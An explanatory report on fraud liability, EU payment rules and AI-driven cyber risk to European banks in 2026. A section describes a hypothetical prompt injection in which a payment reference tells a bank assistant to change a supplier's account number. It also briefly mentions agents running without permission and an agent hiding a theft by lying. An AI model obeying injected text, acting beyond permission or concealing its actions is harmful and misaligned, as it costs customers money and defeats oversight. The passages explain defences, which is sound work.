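| Threshold | Frauds caught (of 20) | False alarms | Alerts per real fraud |
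|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags few payments | 12 | 100 | 9 |
| Middle: the detector above | 18 | 1,000 | 57 |
| Loose: flags many payments | 19 | 5,000 | 264 |

Better data can improve all three rows at once, for example if banks tell each other which accounts have received stolen money. A fraud unlike anything in the training data can make them all worse. Victims may also take weeks to realise they have been defrauded, and until they do, the bank records those payments as legitimate.

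### The new EU payment rules

The EU has agreed to make banks and online platforms bear more of the fraud losses, but the new rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive, known as PSD3. The final texts came out on 23 April 2026 (Clifford Chance, *Impact of PSD3*, 2026), and the Parliament's economic committee approved them on 5 May (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026). Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), expected a vote of the full Parliament and publication to follow in the second half of the year.

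According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its rules on payee checks after 27 months. If the regulation is published in the second half of 2026, the main rules will start to apply in 2028 and the rules on payee checks between late 2028 and spring 2029. In December 2026 banks were therefore still working under the 2015 directive, PSD2.

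Under the refund changes described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank will be liable for the full amount if a criminal starts or alters a payment. The bank must also refund everything if a criminal poses as one of its employees and tricks a customer into approving a payment, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. Mondaq adds that a bank's failure to monitor payments properly can affect whether it owes a refund.

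Banks will have to offer spending limits and ways to block payments, and the receiving bank must freeze a transfer it finds suspicious. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a payee check on euro transfers, comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. The regulation extends this check, free of charge, to all credit transfers. The check would catch the altered builder's invoice if the criminal's account was in another name, but it does much less against a criminal who tells the victim which name to enter.

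Online platforms, such as social networks, have a narrower duty. A platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it must compensate a bank that has refunded the victim.

### Who should pay?

Banks argue that they see only the last step of a fraud that began elsewhere, in an advertisement, message or phone call. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) makes this argument and calls for clear responsibility across the digital companies involved. If banks pay for every loss, social networks have no reason to turn down scammers' advertising money. Bankers also worry that customers who can count on a refund will be less careful, and that some will make false claims.

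The case for consumers starts with the fact that they bear 85% of the losses on fraudulent transfers, although they have less information than anyone else involved. A retired teacher sending money to a "safe account" cannot see that the account is three days old and has already received money from six strangers, but the bank that holds it can.

Liability also affects how thoroughly a bank checks for fraud. In the invented example above, suppose that each fraud takes €5,000, each alert costs €6 to check, and the bank stops every fraud it flags. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 906 alerts, at a cost of about €5,400, and prevents six more frauds worth €30,000. The change is clearly worthwhile overall, but a bank that bears only 15% of losses saves just €4,500 and so loses money by making it. A bank that bears all the losses gains almost €25,000. Moving on to the loose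 threshold would cost about €24,000 to prevent one fraud of €5,000, so even a bank with full liability would have no financial reason to do it. These figures exclude the nuisance to honest customers, which is a reason for fewer alerts, and the harm to the bank's reputation, which is a reason for more.

Platforms can argue that EU law does not require them to check everything their users post, and that they never handle the money. This argument is stronger for private messages than for advertisements, which platforms sell and could check before running them. *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Ireland's central bank called on banks and technology firms in September 2026 to do more to prevent fraud. By December, more than 10% of people in Ireland had reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according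 to *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (The Irish Times, 2026).

The EU's compromise leaves out the fraud that British victims most often link to AI. The new right to a refund covers only customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, so it does not help a person who sees a fake celebrity video and sends €20,000 to a false investment site. Platforms are liable only to banks that have refunded a customer, so the platform that showed the video would normally owe nothing either, unless the bank had paid because of its own failings or out of goodwill.

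## Spring and summer 2026: AI models that find software flaws

Criminals can look for flaws in a bank's software instead of trying to fool its customers, but this used to take skills that few people had. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven.

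Anthropic reported that in a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It needed almost no human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers of both programs have since issued patches. Both programs were old and well tested, and banks trust much of their own software for those same reasons.

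By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the company's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers and whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that about 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. If the checked flaws were typical, the model had found roughly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source code.

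OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to selected users, through a programme called Daybreak. European banks had little access to either model at first. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the developers began mainly with American institutions and later admitted some in the EU, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, citing US export controls. On 6 October it opened a broader programme for vetted security professionals, with three levels of access, which included a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. (The ECB returned to the subject of unequal access in November.)

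### What outside testers found

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, carry more weight than Anthropic's own claims, because Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive. One of the Institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first contact to complete takeover. The ESRB estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Models released in late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, or about 11 steps, while the spring 2026 models could complete all 32. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a separate task that takes a human expert around 12 hours, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

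However, the simulated networks were small and undefended, whereas bank staff watch for unusual activity and can cut off an intruder. The Bank of England therefore cautioned that the tests did not show models could reliably attack well-defended targets. It also cited the evaluation group METR, which found in May that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start running without permission but could not keep this up robustly. METR was not testing attacks on other organisations, so its finding is only indirect evidence about banks.

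The tests may also have understated what the models could do. The AI Security Institute gave several reasons to think so, and the ESRB pointed out that developers had trained these models to write good code, not to find flaws. A model trained specifically to find flaws would presumably do better.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He may be right about the comparison, since Anthropic itself acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If ordinary models are nearly as good, keeping Mythos away from criminals protects banks less.

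### The race between attack and repair

Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the supplier privately and gives it time to write a patch, by convention up to 90 days, before making the flaw public. Attackers who did not already know about the flaw can start work on an attack that day, while banks are still testing the patch.

Suppose a bank installs a patch 30 days after disclosure and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw. The bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank is exposed for 28. To get back to 10, it must patch by day 12, which is 18 days sooner than before.

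| | Attack ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | day 20 | day 30 | 10 |
| Attackers speed up | day 2 | day 30 | 28 |
| Bank catches up | day 2 | day 12 | 10 |
| Bank matches the attackers | day 2 | day 2 | 0 |
| Attackers find the flaw first | 15 days before disclosure | day 12 | 27 |

In the last row, the bank would already have been exposed for 15 days even if it patched on the day of disclosure. It therefore also needs defences that work against unknown flaws, such as barriers that stop an intruder in the email system from reaching the payment system.

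The bank may have less than two days. The ESRB reported that current models could shorten the whole process to well under a day. A patch also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, and the ESRB expects that they will sometimes be able to use that clue before a bank has finished testing the patch. It called these periods "unpatchable time windows".

If the chance of a break-in is roughly the same on each day a bank is exposed, going from 10 days to 28 nearly triples the overall chance. An exposed bank may still avoid a break-in, because attackers may pick other targets or its remaining defences may hold.

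The example also assumes that the bank keeps its 30-day pace, which may not be realistic if AI finds many more flaws. A team that can handle 40 urgent patches a month would keep up if 30 arrived each month, but if 50 arrived, 60 would be waiting after half a year. A new patch at the back of that queue would wait an extra 45 days, even though the team was working as fast as before. AI can therefore lengthen a bank's exposure both by making attackers quicker and by giving defenders more to do.

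Banks normally rank flaws by severity, likelihood of exploitation and potential damage, and patch the minor ones later. This works well when few flaws are critical, but when a great many are, ranking them saves little time and the minor flaws wait even longer. The ESRB warned that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

### Why banks can't simply patch faster

Banks test patches because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cited estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

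Before installing a patch, a bank must confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find the affected systems and the services that depend on them, and assign the work to the right team. It then tests the patch and chooses a safe time to install it. EU rules require structured testing and approval of such changes. A bank could automate some of these steps, but most banks designed their procedures to prevent outages, at a time when a delay of a few weeks seemed to do little harm.

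Flaws in old systems take longer to fix. The supplier of a thirty-year-old ledger program may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business, and few of the bank's current staff may understand the code. If dozens of newer systems depend on the ledger, the bank has to test all of them after each change. Replacing the program would take years. In the meantime, the bank can restrict which people and systems may connect to it, which reduces the danger without removing the flaw.

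Banks also rely on others to write many of the patches, so even a bank with a perfect internal process would have had to wait. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by its model took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers of open-source software had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

Installing patches in a hurry can itself cause outages. If a hypothetical bank installs 100 urgent patches a year and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, it can expect one outage every two years. With 400 patches, it can expect two a year. If it also tests less and the chance rises to 2%, it can expect eight. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB said that banks facing too many critical patches may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less.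 Customers could therefore lose service because AI finds more flaws, even if no criminal uses it.

### The EBA's June report

The EBA discussed the new models in its June Risk Assessment Report, citing a warning from CERT-EU that the most advanced models could exploit flaws at a pace that "fundamentally breaks the traditional patch cycle". The EBA said such models might reveal a very large number of flaws at once, including previously unknown ones in major operating systems, and that defenders would find it very difficult to fix them as quickly.

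It concluded that banks may be especially vulnerable if they lack the capacity to respond quickly and cannot acquire it. A bigger security budget alone may not solve this for a regional bank, which still has to find specialists whom other banks are also trying to hire. The EBA feared that the models might widen the gap between large and small banks.

There is good reason to expect this, because many security costs, such as software licences and a minimum number of specialists, do not shrink much with the size of the bank and so take up a larger share of a small bank's budget. But the Bank of England noted that some smaller firms rely more on outside software suppliers and so have simpler systems of their own. Their suppliers are responsible for much of the patching. A savings bank that rents its core system from a competent supplier may be patched sooner than a large bank with forty years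 of its own code, though a slow supplier leaves all its customers exposed at once. The EBA gave no figures on how fast small and large banks patch, so its concern is plausible but untested.

The EBA advised banks to protect their source code, reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, check and update software more often, and revise their plans for keeping services running. It also thought they should use AI to test their own security, but warned them not to depend on it too much.

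The EBA's data showed no material rise in cyberattacks, but both the survey answers and the incident reports it cited ended in March, before Anthropic's announcement. Even then, the survey showed one small sign of an increase, with 11% of banks reporting 11 or more cyberattacks, up from 7% in the previous round.

### How a risk can rise before incidents do

Before a dangerous new AI capability shows up in a supervisor's statistics, criminals must get access to a capable model, learn to use it and choose a target. The attack must then succeed, and the bank must notice and report it. Any of these steps can take months.

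In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) explained to the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee why little seemed to have gone wrong so far. He wrote that the developers had restricted their most powerful models, that the models were expensive to use at scale, and that people seemed to have used them mainly to find and fix flaws. He did not expect these limits to last.

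The Bank of England gives several reasons for agreeing. Criminals could steal a model, take over an approved user's account or get round a model's safeguards. The cost of running models has also been falling. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best restricted models by only four to eight months, and their safeguards are often easy to remove.

Changes in risk are also hard to detect when attacks are rare. Suppose that new models triple a bank's yearly chance of a severe attack, from 2% to 6%. The bank would still have a 94% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 98% before, so its managers would learn almost nothing from such a year. But a supervisor of 100 such banks would expect six severe attacks a year instead of two, and could probably tell the difference within a year or two.

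But if the danger is a single flaw in software that all 100 banks use, the banks are attacked together or not at all, so the supervisor has hardly more evidence than one bank does. The ESRB and the Bank of England worried most about this sort of event.

A warning that can't be refuted by a year with few losses is open to abuse, because an authority could repeat it forever. Better evidence would come from measures that should change before losses do, such as the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack that uses it, the time banks take to patch critical flaws, and the number of critical flaws still open. If these stayed flat for two years while models kept improving, the case for alarm would be much weaker. The EBA published none of these measures in June.

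### The ECB's letter to large banks

The ECB had been pressing banks to prepare since at least May, when its board member Frank Elderson urged them to strengthen their defences and patch faster, according to *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks* (Cygnus, 2026). On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every significant bank. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), she argued that the models do not create entirely new risks but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones, and that the change is permanent.

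| Who must act | What the letter provides for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Each significant bank | Assess how the new threats affect it | without delay |
| Each significant bank | Fix ICT weaknesses that supervisors have already found | without delay |
| Each significant bank | Send an action plan to its supervisory team | by 31 October 2026 |
| Each significant bank | Return the yearly IT risk questionnaire | February 2027, moved from September 2026 |
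| ECB | Compare the plans and share its conclusions with banks | no date |
| ECB | Write separately about quantum computers and encryption | no date |

The plan had to name the measures, the people responsible, the resources and the timetable. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to concentrate on four things.

- **Exposed systems.** Banks should list their software, including open-source components, and give priority to whatever attackers can reach from the internet.
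- **Patching.** They should prepare for more patches, arriving more often, and make sure that they have the staff. Contracts with suppliers should allow for urgent changes.
- **Detection.** They should watch access records and network traffic more closely for signs of an intruder.
- **Management and suppliers.** Boards should check whether budgets and staffing are sufficient, and banks should find out whether their suppliers are ready to patch faster.

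Buch asked banks to replace outdated systems in the longer term, or to add extra controls where replacement is not feasible. Buch also asked them to assume that attackers will sometimes get in, to divide their networks so that one break-in does not give access to everything, and to rehearse recovering from large attacks and cloud failures.

The letter sets no maximum number of days for installing a critical patch. The bank in the example above could submit a plan to go from 30 days to 12 by the end of 2028, and its supervisors would have to judge whether that was good enough. Leaving out a maximum is probably sensible, because a single limit would be too strict for an old ledger and too lax for a login page. But outsiders cannot see the plans, so they will find it hard to check the letter's effect.

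Delaying the questionnaire is a small but useful concession, because the specialists who fill in the ECB's forms may be the same people who install patches. Buch wrote that the ECB might also adjust some inspections to free up their time.

### The ESRB's warning and the Bank of England's report

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter. It called the new models a source of systemic risk, a danger to the financial system as a whole, and found that no fully effective framework yet exists to contain it. It expected attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit gradually over the next few years.

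The ESRB based much of its argument on inequality. Attackers can adopt a new model at once, while banks must keep services running and follow rules about changes. Well-funded institutions can adapt sooner than poorly funded ones. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese, so a foreign government could decide whether European banks get the best tools. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, organised criminals use such models against smaller banks and other weakly protected firms. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but one fails and the authorities have to step in.

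The ESRB mainly asked governments and authorities to ensure timely access to new models across all EU countries and types of financial institution. It also wanted authorities to make sure that payment and settlement systems are well protected and that banks' boards invest in defence. In its press release, the ESRB called on the EU to build its own capacity and expertise. Nobody has to respond, because this was a warning, not a recommendation, but the ESRB promised to reassess the matter every quarter and consider further steps.

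The EBA and its two sister agencies supported the warning. They said they were working with national authorities to clarify what supervisors expect of financial firms, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

Wider access adds risk, because each additional user is another account that a criminal might take over. Bailey thought some restriction was an important part of managing the risk, though he also wanted more international cooperation. The ESRB put more weight on the harm to those without access. The benefit of access depends partly on how a bank uses it. A bank that writes much of its own software could gain a lot, but one that already has 60 patches waiting gains little from a tool that finds another 200 flaws.

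The Bank of England also published its report on 7 July. It argued that the outcome depends on how quickly the models improve, how soon criminals get them and how fast firms adapt. It described three scenarios without giving their probabilities. In the best case, defenders stay ahead, but firms must patch constantly and come to depend on a few AI companies for defence. In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well, but problems come through shared suppliers, telecoms or energy. In the worst case, unrepaired flaws pile up, criminals exploit the same ones at many firms, and suppliers cannot help all their customers at once. In all three scenarios, the Bank expected faster patching to cause more errors and increase the risk of disruption.

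It told firms to follow a statement that British authorities had issued in May, which, like the ECB's letter, covers board responsibility, faster patching, supplier checks and recovery. The Bank also suggested that the authorities consider whether the most important services need something more ambitious, either a way to rebuild their systems from nothing in an isolated environment or a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum level of service. These measures would help after any kind of attack, including one through a flaw that nobody knew about.

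The Bank also wanted the UK to start operating its own regime for critical technology suppliers. The EU had named its first nineteen critical suppliers eight months earlier. Bailey wrote on 9 July that he expected the UK to designate its first within days.

### Do defenders gain more?

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI models that find software flaws will favour defenders in the long run. A software owner can use the same model as a thief to find flaws, then repair them permanently. If the owner runs the model first and fixes everything it finds, a thief who later gets the same model will find much less. Owners can also check new software before they release it. The article suggests that Anthropic's restricted release was partly a publicity stunt. The ESRB likewise expected the models' defensive value to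 outweigh their offensive value in the long run.

There was already evidence of this by the summer. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities in its products each month, but in May it disclosed 26, most of which AI models had found. Anthropic's model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw, which the library's developers have since patched, could have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Anthropic reported that the model also helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

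Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, however, were repairing their own code, so they could act on the results at once. The same was true of businesses that used Claude Security, a tool Anthropic built on a publicly available model. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Open-source projects patched far fewer, even though the more powerful model was finding their flaws. Alan Coopersmith copied the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. Schneier found it odd that so few had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

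Anthropic answered part of this criticism in its May report, saying that many projects were still within the 90-day window, some had probably patched without announcing it, and the rest were overloaded. Its later figures allow a check of the 90-day explanation. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
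| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, at least 967 of those early reports had no known patch more than five months later. The number of dangerous flaws left unpatched is lower, because some reports were mistaken or concerned minor problems, and Anthropic does not learn of every patch. But the 90-day window explains only part of the shortfall.

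As with Firefox, a bank can repair the flaws a model finds in its own software if it has the staff. It has to wait for others to repair open-source components and old products. The Bank of England estimated that open-weight models would take four to eight months to catch up, which gives the maintainers of that software a rough deadline. For many of the flaws reported in May, they had used most of that time by November.

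## September and October 2026: Banks' own use of AI as a source of risk

A bank that uses AI to repair its software also takes on a new system that can go wrong. By autumn 2026 most large euro-area banks were using AI for many purposes besides security.

### How far AI has spread

Nearly nine in ten significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' account of Christine Lagarde's speech in Frankfurt. The ECB dates the speech, *Where AI risks meet* (2026), to 1 October 2026. Two members of the ECB's Supervisory Board had made similar observations early in the year. Patrick Montagner noted that a large majority of ECB-supervised banks already use AI, including generative AI, in credit scoring and other functions, according to the consultancy iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, placed AI "firmly at"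 the core of banking.

Lagarde's figure counts the banks that use AI, not the systems they run. A bank where fifty employees are trying out a tool for drafting emails counts as much as one whose assistant answers a million customers a month. In a pilot, a bank tries a system on a small group and an employee can check each result, but once the system handles real customers' business, nobody has time to check everything. If a bank with 24 pilots and 6 live systems moves 12 of the pilots into live use, it triples its live systems, but the adoption figure stays the same because the bank already counted as a user.

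The figure also leaves out smaller banks. A savings bank may start using generative AI without deciding to, because its office software supplier adds it in an update.

Banks use AI for very different jobs, and some mistakes come to light much sooner than others.

| Use | What the AI does | Possible mistake | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | answers questions, drafts replies | quotes an old fee | the customer, perhaps weeks later |
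| Coding | writes or converts software | leaves out a security check | a reviewer or a test, with luck |
| Credit decisions | estimates whether a borrower will repay | turns down someone who would have repaid | almost nobody |
| Fraud control | scores payments | holds up an honest payment | the customer, at once |
| Security testing | looks for flaws in the bank's systems | misses one | possibly an attacker |

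Credit models are particularly hard to check because a bank only sees how the loans it makes turn out. It can tell from defaults that a model is too lenient, but it has no similar evidence that a model is too strict, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

According to Lagarde, most AI systems now in use have little freedom to act alone. The exceptions are AI agents, which work towards a goal without a person directing each step. They are beginning to make more of the decisions in trading strategies and in the search for flaws in the systems behind trading. In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Asset managers are not banks, and the question combined recommending a trade, which a person can still reject, with making one. Even so, the 5% figure is more informative about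 risk than the nine in ten figure, because it concerns what the AI is allowed to do.

### When an assistant takes orders from a stranger

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) named payments, cyber risk and markets among the areas that AI agents are transforming. Mistakes in payments are often hard to undo.

A hypothetical bank has an assistant that helps small businesses manage their payments. A bakery owner opens the app and types "What came in today?" The bank's software fetches the incoming payments, including the short reference each sender wrote, and passes them to a language model along with the question. The model can also call other programs, including one that changes a supplier's saved account details.

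A criminal has sent the bakery one cent. The reference says that the flour mill has a new account, gives the number and tells the assistant to update it. The model receives the bank's instructions, the owner's question and the criminal's reference as one run of text. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are themselves text, and training makes the model likely to respect them without guaranteeing it. If the model treats the reference as an instruction, it changes the mill's account number. The owner then pays the mill's next invoice, and €8,000 goes to the criminal. Security specialists call this prompt injection. (The payee check would warn her if the new account was in a different name, provided that she read the warning.)

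The bank could screen references for suspicious wording, but a filter that works most of the time is little help against someone who can keep trying. Say the filter stops 99% of attempts, and the criminal sends 500 differently worded payments, spending €5 plus any fees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

An approval rule outside the model would stop the attack. The bank's ordinary software would change a payee's account number only after the customer had approved the new number in the app, with the usual two proofs of identity. The criminal's text could influence the model but not change this rule. The owner, who had only asked what had come in, would see an unexpected request to change the mill's account and could reject it. The rule works less well if the app asks her to approve twenty things a day, because she will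 stop reading them. The bank should save such requests for actions that could cost her money.

### More access than the task needs

Suppose the developers were in a hurry and gave the assistant the same login as the bank's helpline staff. It can then open any customer's records, raise payment limits and cancel standing orders, although it only needs to read the bakery owner's payments to answer her question.

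This can do harm even when nobody intends a crime. If a customer called Maria Silva asks the assistant to cancel a standing order, it might find two customers with that name and cancel the other one's rent payment. A dishonest customer could also ask for somebody else's balance, and only the model's training would stop it from answering.

Security specialists call this control least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. When a customer logs in, the bank issues the assistant a temporary, read-only key that opens only her records and expires when she logs out. The database enforces these limits, so the assistant cannot exceed them even if the model makes a mistake. At a bank with 400,000 customers, the assistant could then open only one customer's records during a session, instead of all 400,000.

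A read-only key would also have protected the flour mill's account number, but a bank that wants its assistant to update payees cannot use one and must rely on the approval rule. Other banks may give up fairly little by using a read-only key. If 850 of every 1,000 requests are questions, a read-only assistant can still answer them, and the bank's staff continue to handle the 150 that change something.

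It is less clear who would bear the bakery's loss. Lagarde raised a similar question at an ECB forum in Sintra on 30 June, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*. She said she could sue a person who stole her money, but asked whether the designer, the developer or the owner would be responsible if an AI agent stole it and lied to hide the theft. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, answered that no single company would decide this. He called for a legal framework and compared it to the rules on stolen credit cards, under which the card company normally refunds the customer.

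Under EU payment law, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, which already settles part of Lagarde's question. The bakery's case is harder because the owner did authorise the payment, but to an account number that the bank's own assistant had changed. Lawyers could argue it either way. If the bank had to refund the owner, whether it could recover the money from the model's supplier would depend largely on their contract.

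### Leaks of confidential data

The simplest kind of leak happens when an employee pastes customer data into a public chatbot. A loan officer who does this to get a summary of a customer's file sends it to a company with which the bank may have no contract. Banning chatbots may not help much if the loan officer then uses one on a private phone. An approved tool, with a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data, is probably safer.

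A bank can also leak data to its own staff. Suppose it builds an assistant that answers questions by searching all its internal documents. A trainee asks about the Lisbon branch and receives a summary of a confidential plan to close it. The plan may have been in a badly protected folder for years, where nobody would have come across it, but the assistant makes it easy to find. Telling the model to keep secrets is not enough to prevent this, so the search software has to check which documents the trainee may read before it passes any to the model.

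Prompt injection can cause leaks too. An agent that reads incoming emails might follow a hidden instruction to send a customer list to an outside address. Filtering the emails has the weakness already described, so it is better to require approval before an agent that handles both confidential data and strangers' text can send anything out of the bank.

A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, but it cannot take back leaked information about a customer's debts or medical history. It therefore has good reason to spend more on preventing leaks than on detecting them.

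### The same error at many banks

DORA provides for oversight of critical providers because an outage at one supplier can disrupt all the banks that rely on it. Banks that use the same AI model can also make the same mistakes, even when there is no outage.

Suppose five banks lend in a region and each wrongly refuses 5% of applicants who would have repaid. If they use unrelated models that make independent errors, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about one in 3.2 million. If they all use the same model and feed it the same information, the chance is one in 20, so all five would refuse about 5,000 of every 100,000 good applicants. Each bank has the same error rate in both cases, so its own tests would not reveal the difference.

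Real banks fall somewhere in between. Unrelated models can make similar errors because they learned from similar data, and banks with the same model may add their own data and lending rules.

In markets, firms reacting in the same way may matter more than any error by a model. The ESRB's scientific advisers, who examined AI's potential systemic risks in *AI and systemic risk* (2025), have warned that firms relying on similar models could react alike to a shock and reinforce price moves, according to The Brussels Times. In the same speech, Lagarde warned that AI agents acting without human oversight could amplify market shocks and distort prices, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*.

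The size of the effect depends on how much selling each fall sets off. Suppose bad news pushes a price down by 2%, and every 1% fall triggers sales that push it down by a further *f*%. The total fall, in percent, is 2 + 2*f* + 2*f*² + …, which equals 2/(1 − *f*) if *f* is below 1.

| Further fall triggered by each 1% fall | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.8% | 10% |

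If firms switch to similar models and *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total fall more than doubles. But the switch could lower *f* if those models tend to buy after a fall. Similar models make a market more uniform, but whether they make it less stable depends on how they trade.

### The ECB's study of AI adoption

Banks that use AI for unrelated tasks can still share a weakness if they rely on the same providers. The ECB published a study of this risk on 18 November, the day before the EBA's warning, as a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review*. The study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), covered both finance and the wider economy. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), it drew on recent surveys and other evidence. It found that banks and asset managers increasingly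 use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and that their reliance on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system.

Banks can share a risk even when they use the same AI model for different jobs. Suppose a supplier updates its model and the new version sometimes misreads numbers in the continental format, reading €1.250,00 as €1.25. One bank uses the model to summarise loan applications and understates applicants' incomes. Another uses it to describe suspicious payments to its fraud team, which now ignores some large ones. A third uses it to write test data for its software. A supervisor who compared the three banks' credit tools would find nothing in common, because only one bank uses the model for credit.

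Surveys are good evidence of how many firms use AI and for what, but weaker evidence of shared risk, because a bank that buys a credit tool from a software company may not know whose model is inside it. The conclusion about AI providers is also about what could happen, not about measured outages or losses. Supervisors could test it better by adding the name of the underlying model to the contract registers that banks keep under DORA and counting how many important functions depend on each model.

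### Price, withdrawal and foreign law

On 23 September the EBA and its two sister agencies published a joint risk update. They named external dependencies, emerging technologies and private credit (lending by funds and other non-banks) as the main vulnerabilities of the EU financial system. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Eba-Eiopa-Esma*, they wrote that reliance on suppliers and infrastructure outside the EU could worsen the effects of geopolitical shocks and operational disruptions. They remained particularly concerned about ICT suppliers outside the European Economic Area and the growing cyber risk from more sophisticated AI models. They still judged the system resilient.

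A bank that rents an American AI model relies on both an outside supplier and an emerging technology. A trade dispute with the United States might normally hurt the bank through the exporters it lends to. If the dispute also cut off the bank's access to the model it uses to assess those exporters, the bank would have more bad loans and be worse at spotting them.

The supplier can also raise its price. Suppose a bank dismisses customer service staff who cost €3 a conversation and uses an AI assistant that costs 5 cents. At 2 million conversations a year, it pays the supplier €100,000. If the supplier raises its price tenfold, the bank will pay €1 million a year unless a rival supplier offers a better price, because going back to human staff would cost €6 million.

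When a bank switches to a rival AI supplier, testing the new model takes longer than connecting it. A programmer may need only an afternoon to connect it, because most language models take in text and return text. But the new model may refuse requests that the old one answered, or phrase a warning in a way that customers misunderstand, so the bank has to retest each task. If it uses AI for 40 tasks and one team needs three weeks to retest each, two teams need 60 weeks. The bank may have to do much of this testing even if it keeps its supplier, because suppliers retire old versions of their models.

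AI companies' finances make it somewhat uncertain what they will charge and whether they will survive. In the foreword to its November review, the ECB noted that their valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, that they are taking on more debt, and that circular financing makes it hard to judge real demand. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The ECB was mainly concerned about investors, but banks are also exposed as customers, because a supplier that can no longer borrow cheaply may have to charge more or drop its less profitable services.

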